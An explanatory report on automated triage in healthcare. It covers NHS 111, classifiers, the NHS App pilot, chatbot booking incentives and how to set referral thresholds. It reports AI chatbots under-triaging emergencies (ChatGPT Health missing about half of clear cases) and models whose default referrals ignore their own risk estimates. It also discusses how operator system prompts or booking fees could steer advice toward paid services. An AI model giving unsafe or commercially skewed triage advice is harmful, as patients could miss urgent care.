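# Automated Triage in Healthcare: How to Judge Whether It Serves Patients

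## What automated triage is and where patients meet it

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and directing them to a service that can provide it. Nurses triage patients who arrive at an emergency department. Elsewhere, triage is done by receptionists, telephone call handlers and, increasingly, software that asks patients about their symptoms. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), explains that triage at first contact is often less about diagnosis than about working out what a patient is asking for and where to send the request. "Front-door system" is the general term for software that patients meet before any clinician and that advises on or decides their access to care.

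### The vocabulary, for one patient

A 58-year-old woman has had a tight chest since supper, and it is now ten o'clock on a Sunday night. She could be having a heart attack, or she could have indigestion or a strained muscle. Whichever triage system she consults will give her a disposition, such as self-care, a routine appointment, care within 24 to 48 hours, or the emergency department now. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, defines a disposition as a level of care plus a time frame. For her, the time frame matters as much as the level of care, because "see a doctor" is dangerous advice if she takes it to mean next week.

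Under-triage means directing her to less urgent care than she needs, such as advising her to ring her general practitioner (GP) in the morning when she is having a heart attack. Sending an ambulance when she has only strained a muscle is over-triage. Under-triage delays her treatment, while over-triage wastes her night and can also affect other patients, because it adds to the crowding of emergency departments, which *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) links to delayed care and adverse outcomes.

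Any disposition may be wrong, so good triage includes safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes should make them seek more urgent care. For a tight chest, those changes are pain spreading to the arm or jaw, breathlessness, sweating or faintness.

Two further terms, sensitivity and specificity, describe a system's record over many patients. Suppose 1,000 people report a tight chest and 50 of them have a true emergency. A system that sends 45 of those 50 to emergency care has a sensitivity of 90%. If it also sends 190 of the other 950, it has correctly held back 760, and its specificity is 80%. The system has still missed five emergencies, and fewer than one in five of the people it sent to hospital needed to go. A system that sent everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a buyer can learn very little from a seller who quotes only one of the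 two figures.

### How four kinds of system reach a disposition

The longest-established kind of automated triage in England is the fixed question tree. NHS 111, the telephone and online service for urgent problems that are not life-threatening, uses one called NHS Pathways, which dates from 2005. NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* reports that all of NHS 111 and half of the English ambulance services use it.

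If the woman with the tight chest rings 111, a trained adviser without clinical qualifications reads questions to her from a screen, in the order described in NHS England's *How it works*. The adviser first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. These opening questions also include whether she thinks she is having something like a heart attack or stroke, because callers who name such a condition are often right. A serious enough answer triggers an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise the adviser selects the chest on a picture of the body, and each answer then determines the next question until the call reaches a disposition, ends early or passes to a clinician. The questions cover dangerous possibilities first, so a long list of them is generally a good sign. The median call in April 2026 took 318 seconds from the start of triage to the end of the advice, according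 to NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026).

Online, she would work through the same algorithm alone. According to the NHS guide for patients, the website covers about 120 topics, handles one symptom at a time and gives no diagnosis. A user with several symptoms must pick the one that bothers her most, whereas a telephone adviser should ask a clinician if the caller has no single worst symptom. This difference may well affect a patient with a tight chest, dizziness and nausea.

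People write every branch of a decision tree and can inspect it. When NHS England reviewed the breathing pathways, for example, it found sections where questions about risk factors for a blood clot in the lung never changed the outcome for callers who were well at the time. It removed those questions for people with no functional impairment. A tree also gives the same result whenever the answers are the same. However, Shaw and colleagues note that such systems may over-triage, or treat cases as more urgent than they are, when they have little information.

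Probabilistic symptom checkers replace the tree with a calculation. They use estimates of how common each condition is in people of a given age and sex, and how often each condition produces each symptom. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of women like this one with a tight chest are having a heart attack, which is odds of 1 to 49. She reports sweating, which is three times as common in heart attacks as in the alternatives, and arm pain, which is two and a half times as common. Multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 2.5 gives 7.5 to 49, or a probability of about 13%. This simple multiplication assumes that the two signs occur independently once the condition is known; fuller models allow for links between them. The software then picks the question whose answer should shift the probabilities most, and repeats the calculation with the new answer.

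To turn a list of likely conditions into a disposition, the designer has to add a threshold, the estimated probability of an emergency above which the system moves the patient to more urgent care. At a threshold of 5%, the woman goes to hospital even though indigestion is the more likely explanation. At 20% she stays at home, although her symptoms and the medical knowledge are the same.

Many general practices now take requests through online forms, and Pulse, a magazine for GPs, mentions chest pain among the complaints submitted this way. A third kind of system, the machine-learning classifier, can sort these requests. Developers train it on past requests labelled, typically, with the urgency that staff gave them. The classifier converts the wording of a new request into numbers, computes a score for each urgency category, and assigns the category with the best score. The training procedure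 finds whatever patterns reproduce the old labels, so nobody writes a rule linking phrases such as "tight" and "since supper" to a category. If the labels came from staff, the classifier has learned to reproduce staff decisions, which may differ from what the patients needed.

Products on sale usually mix this with hand-written clinical rules. Shaw and colleagues describe systems that use the patient's request, the medical record and the capacity of the service. Capacity is an odd input from the patient's point of view, because the number of free appointments has no bearing on what is wrong with her.

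Chatbots built on large language models instead generate a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the conversation given what the model learned in training. Unless a developer adds one, the software has no list of dispositions it must choose from, so the patient has to find any disposition in the prose. In May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. They judged that the right step was to ask for the missing facts, with a brief precaution. The reply began with self-care (sit down, sip water), followed by a long list of signs that would warrant calling an ambulance, then common causes, and finally its questions. Each part was medically relevant, but a dizzy person would have had trouble saying what the advice was. An examiner would have had the same trouble marking it, so Hua and colleagues had to code every reply into one of four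 actions before they could score it.

### Advising, sorting and deciding

A gatekeeper is a person or system whose approval a patient needs to get care. Front-door systems vary widely in how much of this power they have, which is a separate question from how they reach a disposition.

ChatGPT's health feature only advises. OpenAI opened it in July 2026 as a space where users can share their medical records, CBS News reported in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* If such a chatbot suggests antacids, the woman can ignore it and ring for an ambulance, and no appointment depends on its answer. But she may believe it, so bad advice could still keep her from care. Hua and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear written emergency cases.

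Classifiers in general practice sort requests for staff to review. Shaw and colleagues report that final decisions currently remain subject to human review, so in principle the software cannot turn anyone away, but it can influence who waits. A request labelled low priority may sit unread behind a hundred others, and a delay of a few hours can be dangerous if the patient has reported a tight chest. The review also gives less protection if receptionists confirm labels without reading the messages, because they cannot then catch a wrong label.

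Fully automated triage systems book or refuse care without anyone checking the decision. They are not widespread in the NHS, according to Shaw and colleagues, and questions of regulation, safety and liability are still open. The government's plans for the NHS App point towards this kind of triage. Bogdanovic, writing for the think tank Policy Connect, describes AI triage tools that would prompt patients to book an appointment or seek treatment, with full integration hoped for by 2027.

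Yet old-fashioned decision-tree software already makes some decisions that no person reviews. Users of 111 online are offered a call from a nurse only if their answers lead to one, and the NHS guide tells patients that they cannot request it. In 2024/25, only 4% of completed online triages ended in that offer (NHS England, *111 online 2024/25*, 2025). The software ruled out a nurse call for everyone else without anyone looking at the case. These users can still telephone 111, where callers join the same queue for a nurse and wait the same time, so the standard the software must meet remains low.

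A triage tool's power to block access to care therefore depends as much on whether patients have other routes as on the software. During the pandemic, many practices adopted "total triage", at first handling every request remotely. A simple sorting tool that patients must use to reach a practice can do more to keep a patient from a doctor than a far more capable chatbot that she chooses to consult.

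### How widely people use them

The question tree is by far the best-documented form of automated triage. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) reports that NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026 and issued 17.6 million dispositions by telephone. Of those dispositions, 12% were for an ambulance, 7% for a major emergency department, 43% for primary care and 9% for self-care. A clinician assessed 45% of triaged calls, so even this highly scripted service relies heavily on professional judgement. Users completed 738,406 journeys on the website in April 2026. In 2024/25, 44% of completed website triages ended in primary care and 8% in self-care, close to the telephone shares for the matching categories.

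NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026) counts 9.5 million online requests to 5,999 practices that month, 6.1 million of them clinical. Three suppliers sent incomplete data, so the true total is higher. February's total of 8.6 million was 85% higher than a year earlier, according to Healthcare Management's *GPs carry out a record 388m appointments*. These figures cover every online request, however the practice sorts it, so they do not show how many pass through a classifier. Shaw and colleagues write that tools such as Klinik and Patchs AI are starting to be used, but that large-scale adoption is still limited. They add that, beyond the advertising, it is hard to tell how robust the products are.

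Evidence on chatbot use comes mainly from polls, which do not count probabilistic symptom checkers separately. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for health, 25% to work out the cause of symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is triage in the strict sense. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found nearly the same share in February and March, when 16% had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years before.

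In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and around four in ten did not. Many in the second group will have had no reason to, since people also ask about diets and test results.

Two other surveys measured how often people used AI in place of professional care. King's Health Partners (2026), an academic health centre in London, worked with partners to poll 2,093 British adults in March 2026. It found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Of all those who had sought health advice from a chatbot, 21% had decided against professional care because of something it told them. In the United States, Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 14% of recent users had skipped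 a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice. Gallup projects that this represents 14 million adults, which is doubtful. Only a quarter of adults in the survey had ever used AI for health, and 14% of a quarter of American adults is under 10 million.

Skipping a visit isn't always harmful. If the woman's chest is tight from indigestion and a chatbot persuades her to stay at home, triage has worked, and she has avoided a night in hospital. The polls show that chatbots change where people go, but they don't include diagnoses, so they can't show how often the change was for the worse.

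### What patients gain, and compared with what

Speed is the reason people give most often for using AI for health. In KFF's earlier poll, 65% of those who did so named quick or immediate advice as a major reason, and 36% felt more comfortable looking things up in private. King's Health Partners polled British users and found that 39% were unsure whether their concern was serious enough for a GP, which is the question triage is meant to answer, and 25% had been waiting too long for NHS services.

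Night-time access is a second benefit supported by evidence. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in which questions about personal symptoms rose in the evening and at night.

Online forms also let patients avoid the telephone queue. English practices took 31.6 million calls in January 2026, and 8.8 million of them (28%) came between eight and ten in the morning, according to Wessex LMCs (2026), which represents GPs in the south of England. Only about 16% of that month's 9.2 million online requests arrived in those two hours. Patients can evidently send forms when it suits them, but if someone reports chest tightness at midnight, the form helps only if somebody reads it before morning.

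Automated triage should be compared with the care that people get now, which is easy to caricature. NHS 111 took 54 seconds on average to answer a call in 2025/26, and 81% of patients were satisfied with how it handled the whole process. Performance varies, and NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026) puts the average at 80 seconds for July 2026, with 4.6% of callers giving up. Now 73.7% of patients find it easy to contact their practice, up from two-thirds in the summer of 2024. Shaw and colleagues caution that the literature on AI triage at first contact often describes hypothesised benefits, and that digital systems can save effort at one point while creating it at another.

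The comparison also depends on the patient. In England, the woman's alternative to a chatbot on Sunday night is a free call that somebody answers in a minute or two, with a clinician available if needed. Among Americans who use AI for health and live on less than $40,000 a year, 32% told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for using it. For some of them, a chatbot's advice might be the only advice they get before deciding whether to risk the bill for seeing a provider, even if it would be worse than what the woman in England could get by phone.

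## Finding out whose interests the system is built to serve

When the woman with the tight chest describes her symptoms on Sunday night, at least six parties have a stake in the system's answer. She wants the right level of care, soon enough, at a price she can afford. The patients already waiting in the emergency department want her there only if she needs it. Four others gain or lose money depending on where she goes: the clinic or hospital, the insurer or state body that pays the bills, the software developer and, in some products, an advertiser.

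### Who gains from more escalation, and who from less

Under fee-for-service, a provider is paid for each visit, test or procedure. Under capitation, it receives the same sum for each person on its list, however often that person visits. English general practices get much of their income this way. Chatbots for the general public tend to make money from subscriptions, advertising or booking fees.

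| Party | Fee-for-service | Fixed payment per patient | Advertising or subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or hospital | Gains from escalation to services it sells, and earns nothing from self-care | Gains from less use of its own appointments, and from referral elsewhere if another budget pays | Gains from more bookings if it pays for listings or advertisements |
| Insurer or state payer | Gains from less escalation, because it pays each bill | Little changes this year; lower use helps it hold down later payments | Gains from less escalation wherever it still pays the bills |
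| Developer | Gains from more escalation if it shares the income from visits | Gains from less escalation if its contract rewards reduced demand | Gains when users come back; an ambulance ends the conversation |
| Advertiser | Gains from visits if it sells visits | Gains mainly from products that replace a visit | Gains from whichever disposition suits its product, such as self-care for an antacid |

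The effect of a fixed payment depends on what it covers. If the payment covers only the practice's own appointments, the practice saves work whether it sends the woman to hospital or tells her to take an antacid, so it has no financial reason to prefer the correct answer. If the payment also covers hospital care, the practice loses a lot of money when a missed heart attack leads to a week in intensive care. Its interests are then closer to hers, at least for harm that appears while she is still its patient.

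The risk of lawsuits also gives developers a reason to make the system cautious, whoever pays for it, because a missed emergency can end in court and an unnecessary trip to hospital rarely does. Researchers can test for this pressure by experiment, as they can for pressure from advertisers.

None of this proves that a particular system is skewed. Many doctors paid fee-for-service still send patients home with good advice. An incentive only suggests which way a system might be skewed, and finding out whether it influenced the software requires documents.

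### Five places where an objective gets in

Software that learns from past records is trained to predict one column in a table, called the training label, which someone has chosen. Sellers tend to call this label "risk" or "urgency", but it could be the category a receptionist picked, whether a hospital later admitted the patient, or the cost of the patient's care. An evaluator can ask for the label's technical specification, including who or what produced the label. A question tree has no training label, so the equivalent is the written clinical reason for each branch.

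The triage threshold may be a single number in a settings file, but it sets how many missed emergencies the operator accepts to avoid a given number of wasted trips. A reviewer can ask for the current value, who approved it and why, and the log of changes. If the threshold went up the same week the hospital ran out of beds, someone should have to explain why.

A system can also send patients only to the care options built into it. For the triage tool planned for the NHS App, these range from self-care and pharmacies to GP appointments, community services and the emergency department. Amazon describes its Health AI assistant as helping users choose a care option such as a virtual visit, an in-person appointment or urgent care. A buyer needs the full list of dispositions, the services behind each one, and the easily overlooked rule that applies when no slots remain. If the woman needs to see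 someone tonight but the next free appointment is on Thursday, a badly designed system offers her Thursday, changing her disposition without any new medical information.

Operators can also influence chatbots built on large language models through the system prompt, which is text the operator writes and the model receives before the patient's first message. An instruction to recommend the operator's own virtual clinic "where appropriate" could alter thousands of answers without any retraining. Reviewers can ask for the full text and every earlier version. Suppliers may call it confidential, but a hospital or health service can make disclosure a condition of buying.

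Finally, the contract's targets and payment terms show what the supplier must achieve to be paid. A supplier whose fee depends on reducing telephone calls will adjust the product until calls fall. If the contract sets a target for how many patients are diverted from appointments, it should also limit how many of those patients go to an emergency department within a few days.

### When cost stood in for need

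The classic case of a badly chosen training outcome comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined an algorithm using an American hospital's records for 2013 to 2015. The algorithm selected people with complex long-term illness for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. It did not triage new symptoms. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year at the time of the study.

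Each year the software calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year. It used diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider it for their patients above the 55th. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, but spending appears in every insurance claim, so the manufacturer trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical spending.

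The algorithm forecast spending about equally well for the 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in the study. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score failed as a measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients.

Both results hold because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport, time off work or a doctor the patient trusts. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore reproduce that gap. To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below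 it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. But the industry usually compares models by spending, and a buyer who did so would have picked the wrong one, because the highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs under the chronic-conditions model and 16.5% under the cost model.

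Doctors made the final decisions for many patients, but their review did little to help. Of the people who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random within each band of scores and 26.9% if the sickest in each band had been chosen.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data for 3.7 million patients, and the repair was fairly simple. The manufacturer and the researchers worked on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%. Nobody seems to have intended the harm, and predicting cost was standard in the industry, so a reviewer who looks only for bad motives will miss problems like this one.

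Triage records can also be misleading training data. Suppose a classifier learns from whether patients were later admitted to hospital. If the practice wrongly told someone to wait and they then gave up seeking care, the records would show a patient who needed nothing.

Extra data can make a model worse when the outcome it is trained on is only a stand-in for the real one, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppliers therefore can't settle such worries just by pointing to how much data their model uses, as they sometimes do. Suppose two patients each cost $5,000 last year, one living beside a clinic and the other an hour's drive away, and that distance has little effect on health itself. The distant patient probably had to be sicker to cost as much, and will probably be sicker next year too. But the nearby patient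 will probably cost more, because visits are easy. Giving the model their addresses therefore improves its forecast of spending but makes its forecast of need worse. The resulting rule is to leave out any information that, among patients who are otherwise identical in the model's data, predicts a higher value of the stand-in but a lower value of the real outcome, or the reverse.

Applying that rule requires knowing something about the real outcome, and buyers often don't. But a fairly small sample may be enough to compare candidate outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the choice between costs and health need, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data. It reports that the method can identify the less biased outcome.

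### The NHS App pilot in Sussex

The NHS App tool began at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice with 23,000 patients across four sites. Patients describe their problem in the app, which adapts its questions to their answers and may ask for photographs. According to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, the software then writes a summary, a clinician reviews it, and the patient learns the next step by phone or text.

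NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* reports two results from the trial, a 29% drop in the number of people queuing on the phone and steady patient satisfaction. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months (in London, according to HTN) and all users of the app by April 2028.

Neither result shows whether patients got the right care. Suppose 100 people used to ring at eight in the morning and 29 of them now use the app. The phone queue has fallen by 29%, but the practice still has 100 requests and perhaps nobody sees a doctor any sooner. The pilot may have done better than this, but nobody outside it can tell. According to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the telephone to online requests, or whether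 the practice's total workload fell.

Patient satisfaction is also a weak test of triage, because patients can judge whether they got through and whether the questions made sense, but often not whether the advice was right. If the woman with the tight chest receives a prompt, courteous suggestion of antacids, she may rate the service highly on Sunday night even if she has a heart problem.

She would want to know how long people with urgent problems waited between their first request and the care they needed, and how many patients sent to a pharmacy or to self-care were in an emergency department a week later. She would also ask how many people abandoned the questions halfway, and whether those who still telephone now wait longer. Longer telephone waits would affect many patients. In a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse, only 49% of the public said they would be willing to use the feature,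 and NHS England has promised to keep the existing routes open.

The health service has openly stated two aims for the tool. In *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, Clow and Hope (2026) describe both faster access to the right service for people and help for the NHS to "safely divert and reduce avoidable demand". They estimate that 40% of people at GPs and emergency departments could be served elsewhere. Pulse reports that earlier in the year NHS England called the tool necessary because the money to meet demand by other means "isn't there". The two aims are compatible when demand is avoidable, but they conflict when a heart attack looks like indigestion. Safe diversion then depends on the triage threshold and on the clinician who reads the summary.

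It therefore matters whether clinicians remain part of the triage. Clow and Hope write that it will include clinical review. NHS England's announcement describes a tool that either directs patients to a service or gives clinicians the information to prioritise them, so some patients could be directed to a service before a clinician sees their case. If the national version works that way, results from a practice where clinicians reviewed the summaries are weak evidence about its safety.

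A fuller evaluation is under way at the same practice. Oxford's Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences is working with the supplier Visiba Group on a triage system, also reached through the NHS App, that adds information from the patient's medical record. The announced outcomes are waiting times for same-day care, continuity, value for money, and the experience of patients and staff. They should also include missed emergencies, but don't. The project ends in August 2027, by which time the national tool should have reached its first 200,000 patients.

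Using the patient's record could help a great deal, since a tight chest means something different in a woman who has already had a stent. The system also uses a complexity score developed at Johns Hopkins University, which the department describes as validated. Given the findings of Obermeyer and colleagues, the next question is whether the score was validated against illness, use of services or some other outcome.

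### When a shorter queue helps the patient

Throughput matters to patients as well as to the practice. Someone with early sepsis who is fortieth in the phone queue is in danger from the delay, however good the doctor is. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that practices using a product called Smart Triage cut the average wait for an appointment from 11 days to 3. Being seen eight days sooner is a real gain for a patient who has found a lump. According to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*, over a million people can already book through Smart Triage in the app. But an average doesn't show which patients were seen sooner, and the figures would be more persuasive if waits for urgent cases were listed separately.

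In a hypothetical practice that gets 1,000 requests a week, a new tool diverts 200 of them, which frees 200 appointments for other people. Of the diverted patients, 195 needed only a pharmacist and lost nothing, but five should have seen a doctor. Whether patients are better off overall depends on what is wrong with those five, how quickly someone notices, and who gets the 200 appointments.

Higher throughput serves patients if the people diverted get care that works and the time saved goes to sicker people in the same queue. It fails them if the practice uses the saving to cut clinic sessions, if pharmacists send people back, or if the telephone queue shrinks while the online one grows. A practice that makes a patient with a sore knee wait behind one with a tight chest is doing ordinary triage. But if it has no appointments left on Monday and so tells the patient with the tight chest that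 she probably has indigestion, it is refusing her care. Either practice could increase the number of requests handled per hour.

### Companies that give advice and take bookings

In 2026, chatbot companies in the United States moved from giving health advice into arranging care. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) described technology companies racing to become the AI service consumers turn to first for healthcare. OpenAI stayed closest to advice. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* offers help with preparing for appointments and comparing insurance options, and says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI also sells hospitals a separate version that can draft referral letters, used by hospital groups including HCA Healthcare and AdventHealth.

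Amazon has gone further, because it owns the services that its chatbot can recommend. In January it launched Health AI for members of One Medical, its chain of primary care clinics. It extended the assistant to its main website and shopping app on 10 March, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's Health AI agent is now on its website and app* (2026). Health AI can book One Medical appointments and renew prescriptions, which users may choose to fill at Amazon Pharmacy. An Amazon spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that its safety guardrails include referring patients to a provider when a case needs clinical judgement. Such referrals are medically sensible, but they are also sales whenever the provider works for Amazon and the visit carries a charge. An outsider who sees a high rate of escalation therefore can't tell whether the system is being cautious or generating sales without checking which patients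 needed the visit.

Other chatbots have partnered with Zocdoc, an online booking company with more than 200,000 listed providers. HLTH's *Zocdoc and Google Bring Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking to Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini began booking through it for American adults on 13 August. In September Zocdoc added its providers' calendars to a wider network that includes Amazon Health AI and the insurer Blue Shield of California. *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients* (Hughes, 2026) reports that by late October, traffic from AI agents on the platform had grown nearly 30-fold since July, and Zocdoc had opened booking to any agent that registers and gets the patient's consent.

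Meta's assistant, Muse, joined on 3 December. It can also check how much remains of the patient's deductible, the amount she must pay before her insurance contributes. According to Zocdoc, bookings by AI agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse*). That is roughly 180-fold growth in three months, though the starting number is not given and may be tiny.

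Zocdoc's fees give it a financial incentive to connect patients with new doctors. *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable* (Pennic, 2026) explains that providers join the network for free and pay nothing when an existing patient books or when someone searches for a doctor by name. They pay a one-time fee when a new patient discovers them and confirms a booking. Zocdoc's *Care Access Network bookings* lists bookings through insurers' directories and search engines as free, but Zocdoc applies its standard fees when patients find a provider through Gemini. The company therefore earns most clearly when a chatbot user sees a new doctor, and earns no booking fee if she goes back to her own doctor, stays at home or calls an ambulance.

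For a rash or an annual check-up, this arrangement suits almost everybody. A typical Zocdoc appointment is 24 to 72 hours after booking, far better than a month's wait. But the woman with the tight chest could die waiting for an appointment on Tuesday, and a reminder that she still has $3,000 of her deductible to pay might persuade her to wait. Her safety depends on the chatbot ruling out an emergency before it offers her an appointment. Anyone assessing such a product should ask for the rule for when booking becomes available, the formula that ranks providers, and any agreement that gives the chatbot's owner a share of the fee.

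## Setting the point at which a patient is sent to urgent care

No system can completely rule out an emergency from a description of symptoms. Setting the threshold for sending a woman with a tight chest to hospital therefore means weighing the harm of a missed heart attack against the harm of a night wasted there, which depends on values as well as medicine.

### Deriving the threshold

Call the cost of a missed emergency C_miss and the cost of an unnecessary urgent visit C_over. Both can include pain, risk, money and lost time. If p is the probability that the woman has an emergency, advising her to stay at home has an expected cost of p × C_miss, because the advice does harm only if the emergency is real. Sending her to hospital has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, because the trip is wasted only if it isn't. Hospital is the better choice when the first amount is larger than the second,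 which rearranges to:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed emergency is relative to an unnecessary visit. If it is 200 times as bad, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The woman's 13% risk of a heart attack exceeds both. A threshold of 20% would make sense only if a missed heart attack were just four times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

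Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived thresholds of this kind for doctors who must choose between treating a patient, testing further and doing neither. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold for treatment as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. Replacing B with C_miss and H with C_over gives the triage formula. C_miss should therefore include only the harm that urgent care would have prevented. A serious illness can have a low C_miss if a GP could do as much for the patient on Monday as the hospital could tonight.

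Few people can readily say how many times worse one outcome is than another. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, suggest asking how many patients a doctor would put through a procedure to find one who needs it. A urologist who would biopsy at most ten men to find one aggressive prostate cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer, which gives a ratio of 9 and a threshold of 10%. The clinician in charge of a triage service can answer the same question about trips to hospital. A limit of 21 trips to catch one emergency gives a ratio of 20, and a limit of 201 gives a ratio of 200.

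### Two settings for 10,000 contacts

Suppose a service handles 10,000 contacts, of which 200 are emergencies, and its software has two settings. Setting A has the lower threshold, so it sends more patients to urgent care.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Emergencies missed, out of 200 | 10 | 40 |
| People sent unnecessarily, out of 9,800 | 2,940 | 980 |
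| Overall accuracy | 70.5% | 89.8% |
| Total cost if a miss equals 20 unnecessary visits | 3,140 | 1,780 |
| Total cost if a miss equals 200 unnecessary visits | 4,940 | 8,980 |

Setting B has much higher overall accuracy, the share of all contacts that the system gets right, although it misses four times as many emergencies. Accuracy treats a missed heart attack and a wasted trip as equal errors. Because 98% of the contacts are not emergencies, it also mostly reflects how the system handles those. Software that never sent anyone to hospital would be 98% accurate but miss all 200 emergencies.

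The last two rows of the table give the total harm from errors as an equivalent number of unnecessary visits. Setting B does less harm if a missed emergency is as bad as 20 unnecessary visits, but Setting A does less harm if it is as bad as 200. Moving from A to B avoids 1,960 unnecessary visits and adds 30 missed emergencies, so the two settings do equal harm if a miss is as bad as about 65 visits. Anyone who knowingly prefers B therefore judges a miss to be less bad than that.

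The same method can show whether the service needs the software at all. Sending everyone to hospital would catch the ten emergencies that Setting A misses, but it would add 6,860 unnecessary visits, or 686 for each extra emergency caught. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is worse than 686 unnecessary visits would do better without the software. Setting B makes about six unnecessary referrals for each emergency it catches, so sending nobody would be better only for someone who thinks a missed emergency is no worse than about six unnecessary visits.

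A test can fail this comparison even if its statistics look good. Vickers and colleagues describe an invented blood marker that would spare 25 out of 100 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss 3 of the group's 25 aggressive cancers. That saves about eight unnecessary biopsies per missed cancer. A urologist willing to do nine unnecessary biopsies to find one aggressive cancer would do better to ignore the marker and biopsy everyone.

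### How an auditor can use the implied exchange rate

An auditor can calculate this exchange rate without asking anyone about their values. The supplier provides sensitivity and specificity at the current threshold and at one or two alternatives, and the auditor applies them to the service's own numbers. To count the misses, the auditor also needs to follow up a sample of the people the system did not escalate. The auditor can then ask the clinical lead a question such as "Would you miss one more emergency to spare 65 people a trip to hospital?" If the service's policy is to put safety first but its chosen threshold avoids only 15 visits per extra miss, someone needs to explain the difference.

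The figures must come from local patients, because the number of visits saved per additional missed emergency depends on how common emergencies are. If only 100 of the 10,000 contacts were emergencies, the same move from A to B would save 1,980 visits and miss 15 more emergencies, or 132 visits saved per additional miss. Setting B would then be easier to defend, even though the software and its published sensitivity and specificity were unchanged.

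Chatbots built on large language models usually have no explicit threshold to inspect, but in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) inferred one from the models' answers. They used 1,248 versions of the written cases from the earlier test of ChatGPT Health. In one query they asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in a separate query they asked whether the patient should go. They then calculated how much worse a missed emergency would have to be than an unnecessary visit to best explain the decisions, given the probabilities. For example, a model that refers patients once its estimate passes about 9% acts as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

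When the researchers gave no instructions about costs, the implied ratios varied a lot between models and changed when the same model reasoned for longer. An operator who shortens the reasoning to save money could therefore move the threshold without realising it.

This method partly explains why ChatGPT Health missed so many emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was good at ranking the cases by risk. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral normally increases both kinds of referral, so the default answers probably also did not consistently follow the model's own risk estimates. The researchers could not test the product itself, because the version in the original study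 is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

Operators can try to set the threshold by stating in the system prompt how many times worse it is to miss an urgent case than to send a patient to urgent care unnecessarily, but they need to check that the model follows the instruction. GPT-5.4 followed such instructions closely. Claude Fable 5 shifted its threshold in the right direction, but by less than the instruction implied. GPT-5-mini, run with minimal reasoning, hardly changed its threshold.

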